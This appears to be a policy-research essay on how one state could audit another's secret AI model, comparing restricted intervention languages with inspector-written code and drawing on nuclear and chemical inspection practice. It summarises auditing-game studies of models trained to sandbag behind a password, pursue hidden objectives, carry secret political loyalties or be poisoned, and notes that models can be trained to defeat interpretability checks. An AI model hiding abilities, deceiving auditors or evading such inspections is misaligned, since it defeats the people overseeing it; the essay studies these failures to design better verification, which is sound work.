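Using a sparse autoencoder is almost as simple. In its basic form, it multiplies the activations by a table, adds a constant to each result, and sets negative results to zero. Each remaining number shows how strongly one feature, such as "criticism of government regulation", is present. Producing the table takes a long training run on the model's activations. Researchers have published such tables for some open models, but nobody outside State B could have made one for its secret model. State A would have to train one on State B's machines or trust one that State B supplied.

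An inspector needs less freedom for patching than for the "truth" example, in which the researcher chose the new values. State B could require every replacement to come unchanged from another run. This would prevent State A from setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0, which is the easiest way to copy a weight matrix.

Negotiators would do better to agree on a list of methods like this one than on "grey-box" or "white-box" access, the usual terms for partial and full access to a model's internals. Two states could agree to the same term and still disagree about whether it allows fine-tuning, the most useful test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes fine-tuning as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* includes it in grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts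 custom fine-tuning in a third category, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and source code.

### Impossible or only slow

A small language has no gradients, but State A could use it to estimate them. The graph would raise one activation by a small amount *e*, run the rest of the model, and measure the change in the result *s*:

gradient for *x*ᵢ ≈ (*s* after raising *x*ᵢ by *e* − *s* before) / *e*

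A 100-token prompt has 409,600 activations at a layer that outputs 4,096 numbers per token. State A would therefore need 409,601 runs to estimate the gradients that the backward pass calculates after a single run. Casper and colleagues describe the same inefficiency in some attacks on closed models, which use many queries to estimate gradients that white-box access would provide directly.

Approvals can cause longer delays than the language itself. If a search has *r* rounds, and each one needs an approval time *a* and a running time *t*, the total is

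*T* = *r*(*a* + *t*)

With 100 rounds of one minute each, the search takes about 100 days if State B's engineers need a day to approve each request. If audit software approves each one in two seconds, the search takes less than two hours. State A's program can stay on State A's computer, as with Tinker, and use any loops to select the next request. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes AI agents that investigate models in a similar way, by choosing among probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods that researchers have turned into callable tools.

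This arrangement stops working when the next step depends on more data than State B will release. Suppose State A wants to search a billion activations for unusual patterns and design a different experiment for each kind of pattern. A large graph language can pick out the ten most active neurons and switch them off, because selection is an array operation. It can also run alternatives that State A has written out in advance. But a program that chooses freely among experiments after seeing all the data has to run beside the model.

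### What auditing games have found

The argument for looking inside models predates most of the evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that testing a model's replies can reveal a fault, but no finite number of tests can rule one out without further assumptions. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a collection of impartial replies.

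Casper and colleagues also propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on a model, as they could with full access, but cannot copy its parameters. State A could get something close to this through a large graph language or confined code, so the proposal does not settle which design to use. The paper also reviews other people's methods and does not test how well auditors perform with each kind of access.

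An auditing game, in which one team hides something in a model and another tries to find it, does test this. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but directly asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

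State A could run a sparse autoencoder in a restricted language, but neither a graph nor a program running beside the model would give it the training data. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so its win over the team with neither doesn't show how much the model's internals contributed.

A second game is closer to State A's suspicion about biology. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can. Their red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the input contained a hidden password. The team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors.

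The auditors, or blue team, first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but they could not calculate gradients or train the models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could do both. The percentages are their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | Before training was allowed | After |
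|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger that imitated a much smaller model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger that underperformed only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | An honest model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | An honest model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | An honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about only one model in the first phase and two in the second. They initially named Cedar as the only model they were confident anyone should deploy. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably exaggerate how sure the team was.

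Fine-tuning on a single example exposed Cedar, which improved most on the tasks where it had been hiding the most ability. For each task, the auditors took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a problem correctly, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the highest score. They ran out of time to do this for Oak on the hacking puzzles, but the same training, done after the game, raised its score there by 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks had not helped.

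State A could run this method without sending any code, using fixed calls for training and sampling and a count of correct answers after each round of training. A large graph language could also express the whole test, since choosing the best of a fixed number of scores is a simple operation. But one of the sandbaggers improved only when trained on the right task, so State A might need a correct answer to a question about weapons, which it would be reluctant to show State B.

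The test also raises false alarms. Honest Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions when given one example. Choosing the highest of several scores also favours lucky results, so State A would need to run the same procedure on models it knew to be honest. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not reveal hidden ability in any of them, so State A could not assume that a biology model which stopped refusing was performing at its full ability.

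Probes were arguably the best method in the first phase, and a small graph language could have run them. They gave high deception scores for Cedar across many tasks, but double negatives from Baobab and Oak also produced high scores. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on them. Wider access would not have solved this, because the auditors already had the models' weights and could run their own software within the rules.

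The first phase allowed roughly what a small graph language would, and the second added what a large one would, so the game is useful but imperfect evidence about the two kinds of language. The same auditors studied the same models in both phases, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra 80 hours. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for other reasons, and that results from one blue team are not enough to estimate a success rate.

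### Tests on larger sets of models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game many times. They trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as favouring Russia's interests or becoming more cheerful as a conversation continued. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

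| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs | What the interface must allow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Prompts and replies |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts at once | 58.0% | Raw text in batches |
| Making the model write the user's side, with many prompts at once | 53.2% | Raw text in batches |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with many prompts at once | 51.6% | Raw text in batches |
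| Any of these three, without the automatic batches | 34.5–35.0% | Raw text |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% | Reading and writing activations at one layer |

The three best tools used only the model's replies to prompts. A second AI model wrote varied prompts, and the agent received all the replies together. State A could run the second model on its own computer and send each batch of prompts as one request, so it would need few approvals. At 17 bits per token, a 500-token reply takes about 1 kB, so a budget of 1 MB a day would allow about 940 replies. State B would have to accept raw prompts, because some of these tools control the markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

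Tools for examining the models' internals helped in some cases. One group of models had learned to criticise AI regulation by training on documents that described this behaviour. The agent identified the habit in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. But it identified the habit in 15 runs by choosing the first words of many of the model's replies. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained models more strongly not to confess, the agent did worse on average with tools for examining internals than by chatting alone.

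Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without automatic batches, the agent never used it. In other runs it saw relevant features but asked the wrong follow-up questions. A more capable inspector might benefit more from looking inside the model, so these results may reflect the agent as much as the tools.

Black-box methods can fail when the behaviour is narrow. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage violence in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held certain extreme views. Using five prompting methods, the auditor found nothing, even when they knew which views triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, they succeeded in at most 17 per cent of attempts. State A might therefore learn more from an informant than from a better interface. Lamerton and Roger did not test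 methods that examine the model's internals, so their results do not show whether those methods would work.

A language for intervening in a finished model cannot replace access to its training records. An AI model found the harmful examples by reading samples of the training data, although it became less precise when harmless conversations made up more of the data.

Another test shows that access to activations can help when a model misrepresents its own reasoning. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Some models explained their rules truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any method that examined the model's internals. When explanations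 were false or missing, gradients raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any such method can help. Let *I* be the information that a tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the question, the earlier answers and the model's explanation. Measured in natural units, where one bit is about 0.69, this limits the gain in accuracy to

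gain ≤ √(*I* / 2)

If *I* is 0.01, even a perfect auditor gains at most 7 percentage points. The limit is the same whether a graph or a program produced the output. State A benefits from code only if the code extracts information that a graph could not.

For some suspicions, one layer may provide most of this information. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to recognise lies by four open language models. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no activations, 0.92 with only 100 examples and activations from the layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and those activations. Adding layers further from the output helped little on average, although one model, Mistral, continued to benefit.

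The same study shows why State B should not limit every test to that layer. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no decision could not detect the switch, and the layer nearest the input provided useful evidence that was missing from the middle layer. The switch resembles the false answers State A fears, but the experiment used small classifiers and assumed that the developer handed over real activations from the other input, whereas State B might fabricate the activations too.

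The lie detectors also failed to generalise. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the detector for Llama did no better than guessing, and access to more layers made the results worse. State A could have full access and still draw the wrong conclusion because it trained its probe on the wrong examples.

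### How much code would add

None of these studies compares auditors using a graph language with auditors using free code, so the advantage of code over a good graph language has to be inferred. The existing results suggest that it may be modest. The best tools in AuditBench need only text, and the method that exposed Cedar needs only a few calls for training. Zhong and colleagues had an automated system run 78 experiments in search of better methods, and it found only modest gains beyond gradients. A few standard methods might catch most of what inspectors could find with code.

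Even some awkward combinations of methods don't require inspector-written code on State B's machines. AuditBench used a sparse autoencoder to list the 50 strongest features at every token for 50 prompts, then used another AI model to discard the incoherent lists. If each prompt produced 100 tokens and 16 bits identified each feature, the lists would total 500 kB. State B could release them within a budget of 1 MB a day, and State A could filter them at home.

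Most of these results come from models in which researchers planted a habit or rule, or which they told to lie. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the measured benefit of a tool can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Other experiments show better results for methods that examine a model's internals. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the parts of a model's activations that features learned from other models could not explain. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the researchers found this feature by comparing conversations that showed the objective with ones that didn't, and an inspector would first have to find such conversations.

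A stronger objection to a short list of methods is that State B could prepare for them, as it could for a published library of tests. Taylor and colleagues did not let their red team train models to defeat methods that examine a model's internals, although they note that earlier work had shown this to be possible. State B would face no such rule, so State A would want some methods that State B had not seen when it committed to the model.

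However, a new method doesn't always need a new language. If the states had agreed on a small graph language in 2022, it could have run the sparse autoencoders that researchers applied to language models in 2023, provided that State A had a table for the model. It could also have run steering, in which researchers add the difference between two sets of activations to a layer to push the model towards, say, honesty. State A could develop such methods on open models with ordinary code, then translate them into permitted operations. NNsight's move to ordinary Python suggests that researchers value the freedom of ordinary code while they are still working out what to try.

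Translation becomes harder when a method needs a second AI model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of small language models as text and asked which model somebody had poisoned. Astra could not run the models or any code. It identified a model poisoned during its original training in all ten runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in seven of ten. Astra knew that one of the models was poisoned, which made the task easier.

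Nobody has shown that this works on a large model. At five characters per weight, the weights of Llama-3.1-8B would take up 40 billion characters. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) notes that in the original demonstration, Astra read small networks directly but needed code and repeated tests to edit larger language models. If the method became practical for large models, a graph language with only array operations would be a poor way to run it. State B would have to let an AI model chosen by State A read the weights and experiment on them, with only the output budget limiting what the model could report.

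## How nuclear and chemical inspections handled the same problem

If State B let a program read its weights and release only a short answer, it would use an idea from nuclear arms control. Since the 1990s, weapons scientists have built instruments that measure a secret object and show inspectors only an agreed result, such as a red or green light. Chemical weapons inspectors use a milder version in ordinary factories.

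### Two kinds of trust in one machine

As in the Underhanded C Contest, the country that owns the warhead (the host) wants to keep the warhead's design secret, while the inspectors want to know whether a closed container holds what the host declared.

In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Tolk (2007) distinguishes two checks that a measuring instrument must pass. Certification is the host's check that the equipment doesn't reveal secrets. Authentication is the inspectors' check that it works as specified and that nobody has altered it to give false results.

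The side that supplies the equipment can check it easily but makes checking hard for the other side. A detector brought by the inspectors could contain a hidden memory or transmitter, and one supplied by the host could be rigged to show a green light for an empty box. Both sides can take the machine apart beforehand, but whoever handles it last could still change it. After the measurement it may contain secret data, so the host will not let it leave, and the inspectors cannot examine it afterward.

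Tolk lists several ways to reduce these suspicions. Inspectors can buy hardware and software anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which items to alter. They should also buy compilers anonymously, and buy enough processors from a single production lot to last the whole agreement. They can also pick finished units at random and take them to their own laboratory for possibly destructive tests, but only before the units have measured anything secret. Ordinary performance tests are not enough, because a hidden switch could make a device behave correctly during tests and give false results in real use.

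The host has to check for leaks beyond the display, including through radio signals, sound and timing. A strong radioactive source produces enough data sooner than a weak one, so a measurement that finishes quickly could reveal something the display hides.

### Inside an information barrier

An information barrier combines equipment and procedures that keep the measurement secret while showing the agreed result. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes one that the two countries designed together:

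1. A germanium detector picks up gamma rays from a closed container. Their energies depend on the radioactive material inside.
2. An electronic unit records the energies without displaying them.
3. Software compares them with what the declared material should produce.
4. The unit shows a green light if it finds the material, or a red light if the material is absent or there is too little of it.
5. The unit deletes the data.

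Each country built a prototype from standard commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and could then examine the one it removed. Even after a measurement, they could in principle examine every module except the one that had processed the data, so the problem of equipment that cannot leave remained only for that module.

The prototypes tested for cobalt-60, a radioactive material that is not used as the core of a bomb. According to the UK government, this choice let the joint team discuss every technical problem without spreading knowledge about weapons.

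In June 2009 the two countries tested the barrier in a mock inspection. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and British inspectors representing "Luvania" followed an imitation bomb through several days of dismantlement. They used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the declared process.

However, none of their measurements could show that the object was the declared type of bomb to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem and left it unresolved. The host also supplied all the equipment inside the facility, and the two sides only pretended to authenticate and certify it. The exercise therefore tested the inspection routine but provided little evidence that the barrier would withstand a cheating host or a spying inspector.

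The project later moved on to plutonium, checking whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports tests on real samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, followed by changes to make the results more accurate.

The team wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to investigate which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is a high-level language that a compiler must translate for the processor, while assembly code is much closer to the processor's own instructions. A reviewer can usually read a high-level program more easily, but must also trust the compiler. After eight years, the two countries still described the barrier as a research tool and warned that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection.

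### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a larger scheme to let the agency permanently monitor plutonium and uranium from weapons without learning how the weapons worked. *The Trilateral Initiative* is an insider's account by Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project.

The negotiators considered four levels of verification. The least demanding covered only unclassified material, while the most demanding would have followed warheads from the moment they were removed from missiles or other delivery systems. They settled on the second level, which avoided the initialization problem because the agency would accept secret objects without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads.

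They first looked for a measurement that would be physically incapable of revealing secrets, and found none that was suitable. They then turned to information barriers and a short list of attributes, which are broad properties that both sides can discuss openly. For plutonium, the VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* lists three: its presence, its isotopic composition and its mass. If *m*₂₃₉ and *m*₂₄₀ are the amounts of the two main isotopes and *M* is the total mass of plutonium, an object that contained plutonium would pass if

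*m*₂₃₉ / *m*₂₄₀ ≥ 10 and *M* ≥ *M*_min

where *M*_min is a minimum agreed for each facility. Inspectors would learn that the ratio was at least 10, but not whether it was 12 or 20. The fixed threshold matters as much for secrecy as the box around the electronics. If inspectors could reset it before every measurement, ten answers would narrow the ratio to about a thousandth of its possible range.

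An American demonstration for a Russian delegation showed how visitors might gain some confidence in such a device. The operators first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in an open mode. They then switched to a secure mode and measured a weapon component. Finally, they stayed in secure mode and remeasured one of the unclassified samples, which the Russians chose. A consistent result suggested that the secure mode worked, although it couldn't rule out a hidden switch that only a real weapon component would trigger.

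The three parties held 98 joint events over six years, according to a conference talk also called *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Their working group found no technical problem that would prevent IAEA verification, and by November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost agreed on a model legal text. Shea says the project ended because the Bush and Putin administrations supported it less than their predecessors had. Scientists demonstrated a prototype of the plutonium instrument in 2009, long after the negotiations had stopped.

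### Common computers and trusted copies

In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser point out that each of these projects developed its own hardware and software. They propose a common platform that many people could examine and try to break. Their prototype, from Princeton University in 2016, costs about $700 and uses a small commercial computer.

Instead of checking attributes, the device compares each object with a template, a recording of the radiation from a trusted example. For each energy *E*, it calculates *F*(*E*), the share of detected gamma rays with energies up to *E*. It then finds the largest gap between the template and the new object:

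*D* = max |*F*_template(*E*) − *F*_object(*E*)|

If *D* is below 0.010, the device reports a match. In 50 one-minute measurements of the same cobalt source, *D* averaged 0.004. Adding a weak caesium source raised the count rate by about 7 per cent and increased the average *D* over another 50 measurements to 0.016. The device could therefore reliably tell the two cases apart, but neither involved anything like a warhead.

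The comparison takes about five lines of code, but they are written in Python and run on a version of Linux, so an inspector would also have to trust Python, Linux and a circuit board whose design is not entirely public. Kütt and colleagues suggest moving the work to a chip with configurable circuits, which might remove the need for a complex general-purpose processor. They intended the prototype for experiments and for contests like the Underhanded C Contest. It saves a record of every pulse it measures, which helps with debugging, but a host with a real warhead would not accept this.

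Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) explain in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that templates are harder to fool than attributes. Attributes must be broad to protect secrets, so a fake can satisfy them. But a template requires a genuine warhead for the first measurement. They suggest that inspectors choose one at random from a missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles to deter attack is unlikely to fill them with fakes.

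The template itself is secret, and both sides might distrust a computer that stored it. Hecla and Danagoulian's solution is to hide the information before it reaches any electronics. The host builds a mask that complements the warhead's plutonium core. Wherever the core has thickness *t* along a beam of neutrons, the mask has thickness *T* − *t*, so the beam always passes through the same total:

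*t* + (*T* − *t*) = *T*

A genuine core and its mask together look like a flat plate, while a core with the wrong shape or isotopes changes the image or the energies of the neutrons that get through. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated the system but did not build it. In the simulations, 100,000 neutrons were enough to expose a fake made from reactor-grade plutonium.

Sandia tested a related device called CONFIDANTE. It places two objects on opposite sides of a rotating cylinder whose halves have inverse patterns. Radiation from identical objects cancels out, leaving a constant signal. *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* (2017) describes one test in which radiation from identical pieces of plutonium dioxide cancelled out and another in which radiation from two different objects did not. Because the detector records no secrets from a proper match, inspectors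 could control it throughout the measurement. But a slight misalignment could reveal an object's outline, and the two parties would still need to agree on a genuine warhead for comparison.

### Instruments that report only listed chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial plants as well as weapons sites. A plant's owner may have trade secrets unrelated to weapons, and the organisation's main instrument, a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, could expose them. It separates a mixture into its components and records a characteristic pattern for each. Software then compares the patterns with a database.

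The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) requires software that can limit the display to the presence or absence of relevant chemicals. OPCW staff can adjust the sensitivity, the range of masses and the database for each inspection. The rules forbid hidden data storage and require software that others can easily compare with a verified original. The inspected country can check at the point of entry that the instrument suppresses unrelated information, and can exclude equipment that doesn't match the approved description.

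This protection makes the chemists' work harder. The OPCW Laboratory explains that in "restricted" mode they cannot use the general libraries that help identify other substances, so they may be unable to characterise a sample fully. They could also miss a banned chemical that is not in the organisation's own database. In about 2014 the database covered more than 5,000 compounds, while Forman and Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, put the number of registered chemical substances at over 110 million. Most of these have no connection with weapons, but the difference shows how small a share of chemicals the instrument can identify in this mode.

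False alarms could damage relations between countries, so chemical weapons inspectors divide each sample into eight parts. They give one to the inspected country, use two on site and reserve five. If they need further analysis, they send material to at least two independent laboratories. The UK-Norway information barrier, by contrast, deletes its data after each result, so nobody can reanalyse a measurement.

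The restrictions also depend on the reason for the inspection. In routine visits to industry, plant staff take the samples, and the aim is to check for undeclared chemicals on the treaty's lists. In the investigations of alleged chemical attacks that Forman and Gregg describe, the inspectors take the samples themselves. According to the OPCW Laboratory, analysts in these cases can look for chemicals outside the lists.

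### Where the comparison with AI fails

| | Warhead barrier | Routine chemical inspection | Model audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this object contain enough weapons-grade plutonium? | Are there undeclared chemicals from the lists? | Many questions, which change as inspectors learn more |
| Evidence | Radiation that the object gives off by itself | A sample that several laboratories can share | Numbers that the owner's computer produces during a run |
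| Equipment | A small unit that both sides can examine | A portable instrument that member states have approved | A large computer in the owner's building |

Plutonium-239 will emit the same gamma rays in 20 years, so engineers can take a long time to develop one instrument. State A has no comparable signature for dangerous knowledge of biology in a model, and a test that works on one model may fail on the next. If every new test needed its own instrument, certifying and authenticating that instrument could take longer than State B needed to replace the model.

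The OPCW's approach of keeping the same instrument and changing the database and settings suits this problem better. Two states could likewise examine an interpreter once and treat each intervention graph as a new setting. But unlike choosing another chemical from a list, a graph can combine permitted operations into a new kind of measurement, so State B would still have to audit each request.

A more serious difference is how much control the host has over the evidence. In a nuclear inspection, the host can shield a warhead or substitute a fake, but it cannot change the radiation that plutonium gives off. State B's computer produces the activations that State A wants to measure, so it could also produce false ones. An information barrier connected to that computer would process the false numbers correctly and show a green light. State A could not solve this problem by sending a sample to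 independent laboratories, as the OPCW does, because a complete sample of the model would include its weights.

The computer is also much harder to examine than a battery-powered detector. A modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, and a large model needs many processors. State A could test a few to destruction, but could hardly compare every circuit with a trusted copy. The nuclear projects support keeping the interpreter and the equipment that counts its output as small as possible. Tolk's advice to plan for authentication from the first design is also a reason not to start with all of NNsight and PyTorch, which were written for other purposes. A small, trusted output counter would protect State B's secrets, but it would not prove that the larger computer had run the right model.

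Models are in one way easier to compare than warheads, because hashes can show whether two sets of weights are identical without the statistics or careful alignment that radiation measurements require. State A could borrow the surprise visit by randomly choosing a computer that was serving State B's customers. A company is unlikely to give paying customers a deliberately weakened model for long, although the government might keep a stronger one for itself.

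But inspectors who confirm that a copy matches learn little about what other copies exist. They can seal a warhead in a container and follow it until workers dismantle it, whereas State B could copy a model before the inspection and keep the copy elsewhere. The Trilateral Initiative's negotiators based their sampling plans on the idea that the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored material could matter strategically. That reasoning doesn't apply to models, because one hidden copy out of 100 has all the abilities of the original.

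Some of the nuclear procedures would still be useful. State A could check the inspection system with models whose hidden skills both sides knew, then choose one of them to retest after the secret model, as the Russian delegation did with its plutonium sample. State A should also select processors for destructive testing before State B loads its weights, since State B would have good reason to keep the processors afterwards.

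Norway and the United Kingdom's experience also gives State B a reason to consider requests together. In their 2010 paper, they warn that pieces of information can become sensitive when combined, and suggest that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has collected all the requests. That would be difficult in a model audit, because State A may not know its second request until it has the answer to the first. A limit on total output is more practical, but State B would have to set it before knowing what State A might ask.

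State A would also need to learn something about the model before it could choose useful tests. In a later exercise in December 2010, British hosts withheld building plans and details of a container, and described the facility ambiguously. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the Norwegian inspectors could not judge how well their seals and radiation detector would work, and did not develop a suitable inspection strategy. If State B refused to describe its model's layers and components, State A might be able to run tests reliably but have no good basis for deciding where to apply them.

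## Designs that two distrustful states could both accept

State B will refuse an inspection that could expose too much of its model, and State A will refuse one that would probably miss a violation. Each state can quantify its condition, which makes it easier to compare a restricted language with ordinary code.

### What each state needs

State B would decide how much information about a model it can afford to lose, *L*, and what risk it will accept of losing more, ε. Its condition is

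P(more than *L* bits leak during the model's lifetime) ≤ ε

An output budget keeps the leak below *L* as long as the barriers hold. The main remaining risk is a breakout, in which a request gets past the barriers and sends out uncounted data.

State A needs a sufficient chance, *d*, of detecting each violation *v* that the agreement prohibits:

P(detection if State B commits *v*) ≥ *d*

The condition has to hold for each violation separately, because a cheat will pick the one that State A is least likely to detect.

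The size of *d* depends partly on State B's incentives. If State B gains *G* by cheating successfully and loses *C* if State A catches it, cheating doesn't pay on average when

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

If a state would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, any chance of detection above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. State A would want a much higher chance if a single missed violation could lead to an epidemic.

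An honest State B also needs protection from false accusations. If each inspection wrongly reports a violation 1 per cent of the time, ten inspections have almost a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one false report. The states should therefore treat a reported violation as a reason to investigate further. Every design also needs a way to detect substituted activations, or State B could fake a good result.

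### A worked example

Nobody has measured the chances of detection or breakout for a real inspection system, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a graph language can reveal 60 per cent of the violations that State B might commit, and code can reveal 90 per cent. Each inspection has a 63 per cent chance of finding a violation that the method used can reveal. The risk of a breakout is 0.1 per cent per inspection with graphs and 2 per cent with code.

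Let *R* be the share of violations within reach, *q* the chance of finding one of these in a single inspection, and *b* the breakout risk. After *n* independent inspections,

chance of detection = *R* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

chance of a breakout = 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ

| Inspections | Graphs: detection | Graphs: breakout | Code: detection | Code: breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.1% | 57% | 2% |
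| 3 | 57% | 0.3% | 85% | 6% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.5% | 89% | 10% |
| 10 | 60% | 1% | 90% | 18% |
| 30 | 60% | 3% | 90% | 45% |

When inspectors write their own code, the sixth to tenth inspections raise the chance of detection by less than one percentage point and the chance of a breakout by almost nine percentage points. State A would gain little from these inspections, so it could accept a low limit on their number.

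Running more graph inspections never raises detection above 60 per cent. Inspectors can't detect a violation, however often they repeat their requests, if every permitted request gets the same answers from a violating model as from a compliant one. For example, a hidden skill might appear only after somebody trains the model on a correct answer. If the language doesn't allow training, State A could send ten thousand prompts and see the same poor performance each time. Sending many different requests can help only if the answers, taken together, would differ between a violating model and a compliant one.

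State A can also calculate how much a clean record should reassure it. If it starts with a 50 per cent suspicion that State B is cheating, ten clean graph inspections reduce this to 29 per cent, and ten clean code inspections reduce it to 9 per cent. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence as a level an inspecting party might consider sufficient. The ten code inspections would just reach that level, and the ten graph inspections would also reach it if State A's initial suspicion were only 20 per cent.

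These calculations overstate both designs' chances of detecting a violation, because they assume that State B picks its violation without considering what State A can detect. If State B knows the graph language, it can look for a violation in the other 40 per cent, where the chance of detection is zero. This would be harder with code, because State B couldn't know what State A might send. A few code inspections could therefore deter more cheating than the table indicates.

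The inspections may not be independent either. Repeating the same biology questions doesn't give State A another 63 per cent chance. Breakouts could also be linked. The total risk over ten inspections is about 18 per cent if State A has a new 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw in the barriers each time, but only about 2 per cent if that figure is the chance that it already knows of one.

### Fixed tests and shared interpreters

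State B would most easily accept a fixed suite of tests that the two states write together. If the suite contains 100 tests and each returns a pass or fail, State A receives 100 bits, and State B never has to vet new code.

State A gets less from this design. Like a published library of tests, the suite would leave out State A's most sensitive questions, and State A couldn't add a test without State B's consent. Baker and colleagues also warn that a rule based on a benchmark score may not capture what the states want to prevent, and recommend reassessing thresholds as understanding improves. A fixed suite would suit two states that both expect to comply and want some reassurance, but it would be weak protection against a state that planned to cheat, because that state would have helped write the tests.

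A graph language gives State A more freedom, but neither state would trust an interpreter that the other had built alone, just as neither would trust a nuclear detector built that way. For monitoring devices, Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, open-source design that both sides vet, use and perhaps develop together, and the same approach would suit an interpreter.

The states could also agree on a specification and each write an interpreter from it. State B's machines would run every request through both interpreters, in separate processes, and release the answer only if the results matched. If one interpreter falsified a result, or altered it to carry stolen data, the results would not match. This would roughly double the computation required, and both teams might still make the same mistake. The states would also need a rule for harmless differences, such as a count that was off by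 one because two answers nearly tied.

State B could abuse this arrangement by making its interpreter return a different result whenever the answer would be embarrassing. The agreement should therefore treat repeated mismatches as grounds for a closer inspection. Two interpreters also can't protect State A if State B has tampered with the hardware they run on.

The agreement needs a procedure for adding operations as well. If State B can veto any addition, it can freeze the language as soon as State A finds a promising method. If State A can add whatever it likes, the language may gradually turn into ordinary code. A workable procedure might look like this:

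1. State A defines the new operation and supplies code for it. The definition covers how the operation affects the shape, cost and labels of its inputs.
2. Both states test the operation on an openly available model.
3. State B has 60 days to object. It must support an objection with a request that uses the operation to extract something the policy forbids.
4. If State B can't produce one, the operation enters the next version of the language, and both states may use it.

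The last step would discourage State A from proposing an operation that could expose its own models. But State B might fail to find a real leak within 60 days. If the language already has 50 operations, adding one creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new groups of three, so nobody could check every combination by hand. The audit would have to rely on the labels. The states could also set a lower output limit for requests that use a new operation during the operation's first year.

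A public proposal would also warn State B about State A's latest method, so State A could wait to make it until State B had committed to a model, as with a sealed request.

### Code on a jointly secured cluster

Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that each side secures against the other. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the chips and other equipment. The owner supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the cluster.

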